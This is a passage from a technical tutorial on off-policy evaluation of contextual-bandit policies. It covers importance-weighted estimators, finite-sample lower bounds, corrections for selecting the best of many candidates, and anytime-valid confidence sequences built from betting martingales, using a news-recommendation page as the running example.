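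$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\left[\frac{\pi(a_k \mid x_k)}{\bar\mu(a_k \mid x_k)}\,r_k + \sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j\left(1 - \frac{\mu_j(a_k \mid x_k)}{\bar\mu(a_k \mid x_k)}\right)\right]$$

The sum over $j$ has mean zero, so it adds no bias. The analyst chooses the coefficients $\alpha_j$ so that the sum offsets as much of the noise as possible. This requires solving $K$ linear equations on a separate part of the data, but no reward model. With a single logging policy, the correction is zero and the method reduces to IPS.

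The new estimator had a lower error than the existing IPS methods in all 276 comparisons with known propensities, and in 262 of 276 with estimated ones. On one set of handwritten digits, where most records came from a nearly random policy, the standard deviation was 0.037 for IPS with each record's own propensity, 0.025 for balanced IPS, 0.015 for weighted IPS and 0.007 for the new method. The test conditions were favorable, however, because rewards had no randomness and every logging policy was a mixture of the candidate and random choice, so the correction could approximate the candidate closely.

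The theory also assumes that the logs are independent. On a site that trains each policy on the previous records, $\bar\mu$ depends on the rewards in the log, which can bias any method that uses it. Weighting each record by its own propensity avoids this bias. Methods that use $\bar\mu$ also need each logged action's probability under every policy, so the site has to keep its old policies.

None of these formulas corrects for changes in visitors or rewards between logs, so adding last month's log to today's can bias the estimate. Natsubori and colleagues study a related problem, combining data from different hospitals or countries, and warn that simply pooling the data can cause substantial bias. Their method pools only similar sources and uses a reward model for what is specific to the target.

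### Fitting a curve to the propensities

Zhu's estimator replaces importance weights with a fitted curve. It multiplies each record's reward by the candidate's probability of the logged action, then fits a smooth curve $f(p)$ that predicts this product from the propensity $p$. To get the estimate, it sums the curve's values over all the actions in each context and averages these sums over the contexts. IPS corresponds to fitting a straight line through the origin, and a more flexible curve reduces the influence of a few records with tiny propensities.

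Zhu's estimator had a lower error than IPS on eight of the nine datasets. On a set of printed letters, for example, its error was 0.036, compared with 0.070 for IPS. Noise in the propensities raised the error of IPS on the letters to 0.319 but left that of Zhu's estimator almost unchanged at 0.034. The gain comes from smoothing across many different propensities, but the ten-story page has only two, 0.82 and 0.02, so a curve that fits both reproduces IPS almost exactly.

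### Choosing an estimator

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Large log, moderate weights | IPS or self-normalised IPS | Dividing by the total weight hides missing overlap |
| Rewards mostly far from zero | Self-normalised IPS, or IPS with a constant subtracted | Bias in small logs |
| Reward model accurate on held-out records | Doubly robust | A badly scaled model adds noise |
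| Small log with a few huge weights | SWITCH or shrinkage | The model's bias remains as the log grows |
| Two policies that mostly agree | Direct estimate of the difference | Little gain if only one departs from the default |
| Thousands of actions | Group weights with a reward model | Wrong differences within groups |
| Several logging policies | Balanced or optimal weights | Policies trained on the same log |

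A site that retrains often can test its choice of estimator on its own logs. Zhu cites a method by Saito and colleagues that treats one past logging policy as the candidate, estimates its value from the other policies' logs, and compares the estimates with the rewards it earned. The test is most informative if the past policy differed from the others about as much as new candidates do. The analyst should choose an estimator before scoring the real candidate, because trying several and reporting the highest result adds upward bias.

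The estimator with the lowest average error may still be unsafe for a deployment gate. In one of Zhu's simulations, the logging policy favored actions with high rewards and the candidate chose evenly among all 20 actions. The curve estimator had a typical error of 0.040, compared with 0.045 for IPS, but it overestimated the candidate's value by 0.025 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031. Suppose a gate admits a candidate whose estimate is at least 1.645 standard deviations above the baseline's known value. A candidate no better than the baseline would pass about 20% of the time with this bias, compared with about 5% if the estimator were unbiased.

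If the same bias came from a wrong grouping or a fixed reward model, quadrupling the log would halve the standard deviation, leave the bias unchanged and raise the pass rate to 49%. When rewards are nonnegative, clipping biases the estimate downward instead, so the operator mostly risks missing improvements, provided that the baseline's value comes from its own average reward and not from a clipped estimate.

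## Putting a lower bound on a candidate's value

Comparing point estimates is a poor way to decide whether a candidate may replace the baseline. On the ten-story page with 20% exploration and 100,000 visits, the IPS estimate has a standard error of 0.28 points. A candidate exactly as good as the baseline would look better half the time, and one 0.2 points worse would look better about a quarter of the time.

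A gate therefore needs a *lower bound*, a number calculated from the log that lies below the candidate's true value with a stated probability, usually 95%. If the lower bound exceeds the baseline's value, the operator has good evidence of an improvement. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises that a narrow interval above the current policy's value supports deployment, while a wide one is inconclusive. The gate doesn't need an upper bound, so the whole 5% risk of error can go on the lower side. Under the normal approximation described below, using the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval instead would require 42% more visits for the same margin.

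The bounds in this section apply to a log whose length the operator fixed in advance. Checking repeatedly as records arrive raises the risk of a false pass and requires different bounds.

### How many visits each bound needs

Suppose we know from long experience that the baseline's value is 5%. The candidate shows the default story on 70% of visits, where the click rate is 5%, and another story on the rest, where the click rate is 6.7%. Its true value is therefore 5.5%, half a percentage point above the baseline. The term $wr$ that each record contributes to the estimate is 0 without a click, 1.22 for a click on the default story and 50 for a click on another. At the sample sizes below, the margin of error has shrunk to half a point, so the candidate has a roughly even chance of passing.

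Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible contribution, $b$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi) \ge \hat V_{\text{IPS}} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With $b = 50$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes 150 million visits. The inequality must hold in the worst case for that range, where half the records contribute 0, half contribute 50, and the standard deviation is 25. On this page the standard deviation is about 1.

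Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that uses the variance observed in the log, $\hat\sigma^2$:

$$V(\pi) \ge \hat V_{\text{IPS}} - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The largest contribution now matters only in the last term, which shrinks much faster as the log grows. This bound requires about 460,000 visits. If the analyst knew the true variance, the related Bennett's inequality would require 270,000. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes how Hoeffding-type bounds generally depend on the largest weight and Bernstein-type bounds on the mean squared weight. Both kinds hold at any sample size if the records are independent and $b$ is the largest possible contribution.

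The normal approximation needs the fewest visits:

$$V(\pi) \ge \hat V_{\text{IPS}} - 1.645\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

A candidate needs about 110,000 logged visits for an even chance of passing, or 260,000 for an 80% chance. The bound assumes that the average of the records follows a bell curve and that the log contains enough large-weight clicks to measure the variance. A log of 110,000 visits contains about 45 such clicks.

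For plain IPS with non-negative rewards, errors in the normal approximation tend to make the lower bound too low, which is the safe direction. In the earlier medical trial, where high-risk patients rarely got the treatment, the normal interval fell entirely below the true cure rate of 60%, so its lower end was still a valid lower bound. A log with too many large-weight clicks gives a high estimate but also a high variance, which lowers the bound. On the ten-story page with 110,000 visits, a candidate worth exactly 5% would pass about 4% of the time.

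Other estimators lack this protection. Suppose the treatment cured none of the high-risk patients, so that treating everyone would cure 54%. In 61% of such trials, no high-risk patient gets the treatment, and the self-normalised estimate is then about 60%, with a normal lower bound of about 57%. Because that bound is above the true 54%, it would fail in most trials, although it is meant to fail in only 5%.

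### Capping the contributions

The largest possible weight becomes a much bigger obstacle when each record covers a sequence of decisions, because the record's weight is the product of the weights at every step. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) illustrates this with mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. With 20 decisions per run, the largest possible contribution from a single run was about 2.5 billion, but the largest observed in 100,000 runs was 316.

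Their method caps each contribution at a threshold $c$ and applies the empirical Bernstein bound to the capped values $Y_k = \min(w_k r_k, c)$:

$$V(\pi) \ge \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Like clipping, capping can only bias the estimate downward when rewards are non-negative, so a lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also a lower bound on $V(\pi)$. Non-negative rewards also keep every capped value between 0 and $c$, as the Bernstein bound requires. If the log recorded losses instead, where lower is better, capping would make the candidate look better than it is and invalidate the bound.

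Missing overlap is harmless to the bound because it, too, only lowers the expected estimate. Wrong propensities can still push the bound too high.

A low threshold discards much of the candidate's value, while a high one enlarges the last term. The analyst can't choose $c$ by looking at the records that enter the bound, so Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the log. They use its mean and variance to predict which threshold will give the highest bound, then compute the bound on the rest. They call this ad hoc, but it worked well on mountain car, where the best threshold was around 100 and the average contribution was 0.191.

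| Method | 95% lower bound on mountain car |
|---|---|
| Capped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Anderson's inequality uses the whole sorted sample and depends on the largest observed contribution instead of the largest possible one. However, it requires every record to come from the same distribution, so it can't be used with logs from several policies.

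Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on a simulator that Adobe had fitted to data from a large company's website. The baseline received 0.0765 clicks per 20 advertisements and the candidate 0.086. With two million logged sequences, the 95% lower bound on the candidate's value was 0.077, and three million more raised it to 0.0803. Thomas and colleagues thought an improvement from 0.0765 to 0.077 might be too small to justify the cost of deployment, so an operator may want the bound to exceed the baseline by some margin.

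On the ten-story page, capping doesn't help the candidate pass. Clicks that each contribute 50 account for 2 of the candidate's 5.5 percentage points, and a threshold below 37.5 would bring its expected capped value below the baseline's 5%. Capping is most useful when very large weights are possible but account for little of the candidate's value.

### Empirical likelihood

Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2020), in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, make use of the fact that the expected weight is 1. They consider every distribution $Q$ of weights and rewards that satisfies this condition, exclude those that make the observed log too improbable, and take the lowest policy value among the rest:

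$$L = \min_Q\, \mathbf{E}_Q[wr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{E}_Q[w]=1,\quad \sum_k \ln Q(w_k,r_k) \ge \ell_{\max} - 1.35$$

Here $\ell_{\max}$ is the highest log-likelihood of any permitted distribution, and 1.35 is the allowance for a one-sided 95% bound. An efficient algorithm finds the minimum without listing the distributions.

The distribution may include an extreme weight that never occurred in the log, paired with a reward of 0. In the trial where no high-risk patient gets the treatment, the average weight is 0.90, so the method adds a small probability of patients with a weight of 1,000 whom the treatment doesn't cure, to bring the average up to 1. The lower bound therefore stays below 54%, and it would remain correct even if the treatment cured no high-risk patients.

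On the six-visit log, where IPS gave an impossible estimate of 1.04, the best-fitting distribution gives an estimate of 0.50, and the lower bound is 0.14. The lower bound from the normal approximation around the IPS estimate is −0.30. Six records are far too few to trust either bound, because both guarantees hold only as the number of records approaches infinity.

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested 95% intervals on 40 classification datasets, with 60 evaluations of each. The empirical-likelihood intervals contained the true value 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.2% for normal intervals of almost the same width. Binomial intervals reached 99.6% but were typically 2.89 times as wide. The empirical-likelihood method also allows the logging policy to change in response to earlier records, so it suits a site that keeps retraining. For small and medium samples, *Bayesian Inference of Contextual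 Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) develops a Bayesian version that assesses several policies together.

### A bound for the self-normalised estimate

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, found empirical likelihood less reliable. In their simulation with 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655, its lower bound was close to the true value on average but varied a lot between logs, and the bound exceeded the true value too often when the permitted error rate was small.

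Their alternative holds at any sample size. With probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$, for $x \ge 2$,

$$V(\pi) \ge B\,(\hat V_{\text{SN}} - \epsilon) - \sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}}$$

with any negative quantity replaced by 0. The margin $\epsilon$ reflects how much the estimate could change if the logging policy redrew the action in each record. The factor $B$, at most 1, corrects for the bias of dividing by the total weight, and the last term covers chance variation in the contexts. The analyst calculates $\epsilon$ and $B$ by simulating new draws from the logging policy, so the calculation needs the probabilities of all the actions in each logged context.

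After publication, Kuzborskij and colleagues found an error in their treatment of the bias. The corrected theorem requires that in every context exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. This condition holds for classification tasks but not for clicks on news stories. The margin $\epsilon$ also does not depend on how rare the rewards are. Even if the theorem applied to the ten-story page, its formula would require about 24 million visits.

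The bound did well on the kind of problem it covers. Experiments on eight classification datasets compared several methods for choosing among an ideal policy and two policies trained on logged data. The policies selected with the bound earned an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91 on every dataset. Those selected with the empirical-likelihood lower bound earned between 0.21 and 0.71, and those selected with the doubly robust point estimate earned between 0.21 and 0.91.

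### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, compress large contributions instead of cutting them off. For non-negative rewards, their estimator and its lower bound are

$$\hat V_{\text{LS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \frac{\ln(1+\lambda w_k r_k)}{\lambda}, \qquad V(\pi) \ge \hat V_{\text{LS}} - \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}$$

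With $\lambda = 0.006$, a contribution of 1.22 hardly changes, while one of 50 becomes 43.7.

The proof is short. Because each $w_k r_k$ has mean $V(\pi)$ and the records are independent, the product

$$\prod_k \frac{1+\lambda w_k r_k}{1+\lambda V(\pi)}$$

has an expected value of 1. A non-negative quantity with an expected value of 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\ln(1+\lambda V)/\lambda$ is at most $V$, gives the bound. The largest possible weight appears nowhere, so the analyst doesn't need to know it.

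The analyst has to fix $\lambda$ in advance, and the choice affects how many visits the bound needs. With $\lambda = 0.006$, which is close to the best value, the bound needs about 210,000 visits on the ten-story page. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt n$, the setting in the paper's evaluation experiments, it needs 490,000, slightly more than empirical Bernstein.

Sakhi and colleagues used a dataset of chess endgames to compare bounds. The table gives the distance between each bound and the policy's true value, as a percentage of that value.

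| Method | 256 records | 2,048 records | 16,384 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic smoothing | 36% | 16% | 3.5% |
| Adding a constant to each propensity | 37% | 17% | 4.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein with clipped weights | 92% | 44% | 14% |
| Kuzborskij and colleagues | 100% | 65% | 26% |

They also ran 110 selection trials on 11 datasets, each with four candidate policies, including the logging policy. Choosing the highest IPS estimate gave a policy worse than the logging policy in 11 trials, and choosing the highest self-normalised estimate did so in 10. Choosing the highest lower bound never did, whichever bound they used. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy in 86 trials, compared with 85 for the self-normalised estimate, 10 for empirical Bernstein and none for the bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues. The comparison isn't an entirely fair test of that last bound, because the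 experiments used random rewards, which its corrected theorem doesn't cover.

*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) proposes an alternative to this estimator for weighted rewards with heavier tails, and *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) adapts the method to policies retrained as new batches of data arrive.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

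When several candidates are compared, the one with the highest estimate probably scored high partly by luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that this selection also invalidates the usual measures of uncertainty, so a 95% lower bound designed for a single candidate does not give 95% confidence in the best-looking of several.

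Suppose a site trains 288 candidates in a day, all worth exactly 5%, the same as the baseline, and their estimation errors are independent. With 100,000 visits, the highest estimate would be about 5.8% on average. A test with a 5% error rate would wrongly pass about 14 candidates.

The simplest correction for $K$ candidates replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/K$ in each bound. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is then at most $\delta$, even if the candidates resemble one another. The bounds loosen slowly as $K$ grows, as in the earlier comparison with A/B tests.

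| Method | Visits for one candidate | Visits for the best of 288 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 150 million | 430 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 460,000 | 1.2 million |
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda = 0.006$ | 210,000 | 610,000 |
| Normal approximation | 110,000 | 530,000 |

The corrected normal bound relies on the far tail of the normal approximation, where it is least accurate. Zrnic and Fithian's "zoom correction" adapts to the amount of selection bias instead of applying the same penalty in every case.

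The operator can avoid the correction by choosing the winner on one part of the log and computing a bound for the winner alone on another. With 530,000 visits, for example, the site could use 420,000 to choose and 110,000 for the bound. Anyone who compares many learning settings on the same test records, as the tutorial by maxpagels encourages, needs either a correction or fresh data for the winning setting's score.

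### Policies scored on their own training data

Training a policy also selects from a set of candidates, but a far larger one. A sufficiently flexible learner could memorise its training log, picking the displayed story wherever the visitor clicked and another story everywhere else. On that log, the IPS estimate of the policy's value would be about 50 clicks per hundred visits, even if every story's true click rate were 5%. A correction for $K$ candidates helps little here because $K$ is enormous.

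Held-out data solve the problem for IPS, as long as the analyst doesn't keep adjusting the policy in response to its score. However, the policy can't learn from the records set aside for testing. Progressive validation reduces this loss of training data by training on each record after testing on it. Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999) proposed the method in *Beating the Holdout* and found its estimate in many ways as good as a single hold-out estimate, although it uses half as many examples for testing on average.

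A site that retrains every five minutes can do the same with batches, scoring each batch with the policy trained before it arrived. But this bound describes the learning procedure, so bounding the latest policy's value requires records that policy has not trained on. Collecting 110,000 such records would take about two minutes at 1,000 visits per second, but more than three days at Complex's 35,000 recommendation events a day.

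An evaluation that relies on a reward model alone can overstate a policy's value even when the data is split between training and evaluation. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. Standard model-based evaluations still reported employment gains of around 60%. Separate models for training and evaluation can share systematic errors, so the policy tends to choose actions that both models overestimate. Of the 55 papers in the survey that reported gains from data-driven policies, all but two used model-based evaluation. By contrast, IPS on held-out data from a randomised experiment supports valid confidence intervals.

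A valid test can still reject a good candidate because the estimate is too noisy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) trains the policy with the later test in mind. The method trades off the policy's expected gain against that gain divided by the standard error of its estimate, a ratio that determines the chance of passing. The policy with the best chance of passing stays close to the logging policy and makes a small improvement that can be confirmed from the logged data. Moving from that policy towards a larger expected gain always lowers the chance of passing.

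## Bounds that hold while the system keeps running

The bounds in the last section assume that the operator fixes the length of the log in advance and computes the bound only once. This is hard to stick to on a running site. Suppose the operator of the ten-story page tests a candidate on 110,000 visits, and the lower bound comes out just below the baseline's 5%. More visits are already arriving, and recalculating the bound is easy. But if the operator collects more data only when the candidate fails, the candidate gets a second chance to pass by luck.

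### What repeated looking does to the error rate

If a candidate is worth exactly 5%, every pass is a mistake. Under the normal approximation, it passes at the first look in 5% of logs. If the site doubles the log after a first failure and recalculates, the candidate passes at one of the two looks in 8% of logs. The second look adds only three percentage points because half of its data comes from the first look.

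The false-positive rate rises with the number of times accumulating data are tested. McPherson showed that testing trial data ten times as they accumulate raises a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment with no real effects and computed ordinary significance tests after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The false-positive rate rose far above 5% with these tests but stayed below 5% with a method designed for continuous monitoring.

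*Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that if someone stops the first time a test looks significant, the false positive rate approaches 100% in the long run. Once a log has grown a hundredfold, its early records have little effect on the estimate, so the estimate's error is almost independent of what it was before and has a new chance of crossing the significance threshold. If the log keeps growing, there is no limit to the number of these chances.

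An operator who knows the number of looks can set a stricter error threshold for each one. McPherson found that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall error rate at 5%. If the number is unknown, the operator can give look $k$ a share $1/(k(k+1))$ of the permitted error, because these shares add up to 1. This works with any valid interval but wastes a lot of data, since it treats overlapping looks as separate risks. A site that looks every five minutes would reach its 288th look after a day, and the normal bound would then need nearly nine times as many visits as a single look to achieve the same margin.

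### Confidence sequences

A *confidence interval* $C_n$ with error rate $\delta$ promises that, for each sample size $n$ taken alone,

$$\Pr\big(V(\pi) \in C_n\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that makes one promise about all of them together:

$$\Pr\big(V(\pi) \in C_n \text{ for every } n\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

With a 95% confidence sequence, the probability that any of the intervals ever misses the true value is at most 5%. The operator can therefore check the interval after every visit, stop when the result is clear, or continue if it is not. The operator can also keep the highest lower bound seen so far, because if all the intervals contain the true value, it is at least as high as every lower bound.

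### Betting against a policy value

Karampatziakis and colleagues, in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct such a sequence from an imaginary game. Someone claims that the candidate's value is $v$. A sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim, one record at a time. Before record $i$ arrives she chooses a stake $\lambda_i$, using only earlier records. The record then multiplies her wealth by

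$$1 + \lambda_i\,(w_i r_i - v)$$

With a positive stake she gains when the weighted reward is above $v$ and loses when it is below. Weighted rewards can't be negative, so a stake of at most $1/v$ keeps her out of debt. Her wealth after $n$ records is

$$K_n(v) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i\,(w_i r_i - v)\big)$$

If the claim is true, $w_i r_i$ has mean $v$, so the multiplier has mean 1 whatever stake she chose. Her wealth is then a *martingale*, which means that its expected value after the next record equals its present value. No betting system can make money on average in this case.

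If the claim is true, the probability that her wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, by Ville's inequality (1939). To see why, let $\delta$ be 5% and suppose she stops playing once she has 20. Stopping can't raise her average wealth above 1. If she reached 20 in more than 5% of logs, those logs alone would push the average above 1, because her wealth is never negative in the others.

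The analyst therefore runs the game for every possible $v$ and rejects each value for which the sceptic's wealth has ever reached 20. In at least 95% of logs, the analyst never rejects the true value. The values not yet rejected at each step form the confidence sequence.

### The game on the ten-story page

The candidate from the last section has a true value of 5.5%, and the baseline has a value of 5%. For the candidate to pass, the sceptic has to refute the claim that its value is only 5%. The table uses a stake of 0.0062.

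| Outcome of a visit | Weighted reward | Wealth multiplied by | Chance if the value is 5% | Chance if the value is 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click on the default story, which the candidate would also show | 1.22 | 1.007 | 2.87% | 2.87% |
| Click on another story, which the candidate would also show | 50 | 1.31 | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Anything else | 0 | 0.9997 | 97.10% | 97.09% |

If the value is 5%, the sceptic's gains and losses balance. If it is 5.5%, her wealth tends to grow, and it reaches 20 after a little over 210,000 visits on average. The normal approximation requires 260,000 visits for an 80% chance of passing this candidate, and it allows only one look at the data. But the 210,000 figure is an average, so some logs need many more visits, and it assumes that she chose the best stake from the start.

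The stake doesn't affect the guarantee, but it greatly affects how quickly a good candidate passes. At a stake of 0.02, her wealth would shrink in the long run even though she is right, because the many small losses would outweigh the rare large gains. A candidate worth 6% would pass after about 73,000 visits at a stake of 0.0062, and after about 57,000 at its best stake, 0.0123. A good betting strategy learns the stake from the data, for instance by choosing the one that would have earned the most on the records so far.

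The logarithmic smoothing bound from the last section is a game of this kind with a constant stake, so it holds at every look if the analyst fixes $\lambda$ once. Resetting $\lambda$ to $1/\sqrt n$ as the log grows would lose this property.

To get an upper bound, the sceptic bets that $v$ is too high. Betting directly that $w_i r_i$ will be low is dangerous, because one click with a weight of 50 could bankrupt her. She instead uses $w_i(1-r_i)$, which also can't be negative, to bet that the candidate's non-click rate is higher than $1-v$. For a two-sided sequence, she puts half her money into each game.

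### A second bet, on the average weight

Karampatziakis and colleagues let the sceptic bet on the weights as well. With stakes $\lambda_{1}$ and $\lambda_{2}$, which she may change before each record, the multiplier becomes

$$1 + \lambda_{1}(w_i - 1) + \lambda_{2}(w_i r_i - v)$$

The mean weight is 1 whether or not the claim about $v$ is true, so the new bet can't make money by itself. It can cancel noise, though. Setting $\lambda_1 = -\beta\lambda_2$ turns the two bets into a single bet on

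$$\beta + w_i(r_i - \beta) - v$$

This is the earlier trick of subtracting a constant $\beta$ from every reward, which helps most when most rewards are far from zero. If the logged propensities are wrong and the mean weight isn't 1, the sceptic can profit against every $v$. The analyst may then reject every $v$, so an empty confidence sequence is a sign of a faulty log.

To measure coverage, the researchers simulated 1,000 logs of 100,000 records each, with weights of up to 100 and a mean squared weight of 10. The share of logs in which the two-bet sequence had never missed the true value started above the nominal 95% and fell towards it. Coverage for bounds of this kind usually stays far above the nominal rate, as it did for the version without the second bet, so the bounds are wider than necessary.

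Running a separate game for each $v$ is slow. The main algorithm uses the same stakes for all values and aims them at the edge of the current interval, where the verdict is still open. It also forbids any bet that could lose more than half the sceptic's wealth. Under that limit,

$$\ln(1+x) \ge x - 0.77x^2$$

for every possible gain or loss $x$. Adding up the right-hand side gives a lower limit on her log wealth that is quadratic in $v$. The program can then store a few running sums instead of the whole log and find the edge of the interval by solving a quadratic equation.

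| Version | Time for 500,000 records | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Main algorithm, two bets | 32 seconds | Close to the tightest, except in the hardest case |
| One bet only | 14.5 seconds | Wider |
| Separate stakes for each of 200 values of $v$ | 2.9 hours | Tightest |
| Exact log wealth instead of the quadratic limit | 4.4 hours | No narrower than the main algorithm |

At this speed, one machine could follow about 15 candidates on a site with 1,000 visits per second. The version with separate stakes handles about 48 records per second, so it couldn't keep up with even one candidate. All the sequences were wider than the authors' earlier empirical-likelihood interval, which is valid only for a single look at the data.

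The game can also include a reward model. In a test on handwritten digits, adding one made the lower bound much tighter and the upper bound somewhat looser. Splitting the sceptic's money between a game with the model and a game without it made each bound nearly as tight as the better of the two games did, which is useful when the model's quality isn't known in advance. The construction also bounds the difference between a candidate policy and the one in service, and the proposal is to use this bound to gate deployment.

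### Logging policies that learn

The 2021 proofs assume a fixed logging policy, and the two-bet version requires knowing the largest possible weight. A site that retrains every five minutes has no fixed logging policy, and its operators may not know how small its propensities will become. Waudby-Smith and colleagues remove both restrictions.

The first is unnecessary. The martingale argument requires only that each multiplier has mean 1 given everything that came before. Correctly logged propensities ensure this, just as they keep IPS unbiased when the logging policy changes. The contexts don't have to be independent either, as long as the candidate's value stays constant. A separate bound covers values that drift.

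The sceptic needs to know the largest weight only to avoid going into debt. In the one-bet game she can't lose more than $\lambda v$ on any record, however large the weights get, so the game doesn't need a limit on them. The width of the sequence then depends on the variance that actually occurs, whereas a bound based on the rare weight of 1,000 in the earlier medical trial would be far too wide.

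A reward model brings the problem back. If the model predicts a click on a story with a weight of 1,000 and no click follows, the doubly robust correction is −1,000 times the prediction. To survive such a record, the sceptic would have to keep her stakes tiny. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore cap the model's prediction for an action with weight $w$ at $k/w$. No contribution can then fall below $-k$, and the sceptic can safely stake anything below

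$$\frac{1}{v+k}$$

With $k=0$ the method is plain IPS, and with no cap it is the ordinary doubly robust estimator. A larger $k$ lets the model remove more noise, which tightens the bound once the log is long. It also rules out the large early bets that reject implausible values quickly, so the bound is looser at first. The paper's simulations show this trade-off clearly, but they used rewards that were easy to predict. The paper suggests setting $k$ to, for example, the median of the weights so far.

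The choice hardly matters on the ten-story page. With $k = 2.5$, a prediction of 5% is unchanged even at a weight of 50. The largest safe stake falls from 20 to 0.39, still far above the useful stakes of around 0.006. But even a good model gains little on this page, as before.

To compare two policies directly, with weights $w^{(1)}$ and $w^{(2)}$, the authors bet on

$$\theta_i = w^{(1)}_i r_i - \big[1 - w^{(2)}_i(1-r_i)\big]$$

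$\theta_i$ has mean $V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_2)$ and never falls below −1, so the same proof applies and the two policies don't need separate intervals. It works well when the baseline is the logging policy, because $w^{(2)}$ is then 1 and $\theta_i$ reduces to $w^{(1)}_i r_i - r_i$. If the baseline has large weights, they apply to the non-clicks and make the comparison very noisy.

### Normal approximations for a system that learns

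Betting bounds hold at any sample size, but they are wider as a result. Many analysts prefer an approximation that becomes accurate in large logs. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes one such approximation, the asymptotic confidence sequences reported by Adobe's commercial A/B testing service. These sequences allow continuous monitoring, and the team tested them on thousands of real experiments, all of them live tests in which every weight is moderate.

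Logs from a learning system are harder to use, because such systems tend to explore less as they become more confident. Suppose a system shows the match report with probability $1/\sqrt t$ on visit $t$. For a candidate that always shows the report, the weight is 100 on visit 10,000 and 1,000 on visit one million. The latest records are the noisiest, so quadrupling the log reduces the standard error by only about 30% instead of by half.

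A bell curve describes the average of such records only if no small group of them dominates and the total variance would be about the same in every repetition of the experiment. The first condition can fail as exploration fades. The usual remedy is to give noisier records less weight, estimating each record's noise from earlier ones. But if the smallest propensity shrinks like $t^{-\alpha}$, the main methods from 2021 require $\alpha$ to be at most about 1/2, and one of them requires 1/3 for its variance estimate, according to *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026).

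Fixed exploration doesn't guarantee the second condition. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, simulated an upper-confidence-bound algorithm with two actions and enough random choice to keep every propensity at 0.01 or above. One action had a mean reward of 1/2 and the other 1/12, regardless of context. The algorithm used a misspecified model in which rewards were proportional to the context, a number that was either −4 or 1.

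Under that assumption, the fitted slope for an action depends on the contexts in which the algorithm has tried it, which in turn determines where the algorithm tries it next. This feedback has two stable outcomes, and in 2,500 runs of 10,000 steps, the algorithm settled near one or the other depending on chance early in the run. The propensities, and so the variance of a weighted estimate, differed between the two groups of runs. Guo and Xu examined a regression coefficient estimated with inverse-propensity weights. In large samples the estimate was centred on the true value, but its errors followed a mixture of two distributions instead of a single normal distribution, so the standard interval was invalid. With purely random logging, the errors were normal.

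Guo and Xu's theory, which also covers policy values, requires the inverse propensities to converge after suitable scaling. If they do, exploration may fade at any rate slower than $1/t$. Algorithms that ignore context meet this condition if one action is clearly best and exploration fades slowly enough. Among algorithms that use context, those that change their probabilities smoothly with the predicted reward are more stable than those that switch abruptly to the action with the highest prediction. Guo and Xu favor a fixed minimum probability for every action, partly because a wrong model gives no good reason to choose any action with certainty.

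The betting construction doesn't require the propensities to converge. It uses the mean of each record given the past and doesn't assume a particular distribution for the total error, so the guarantee would hold for both groups of runs in Guo and Xu's example. This is a good reason to accept a wider bound for an automatic gate that nobody supervises.

### Is a better policy available at all?

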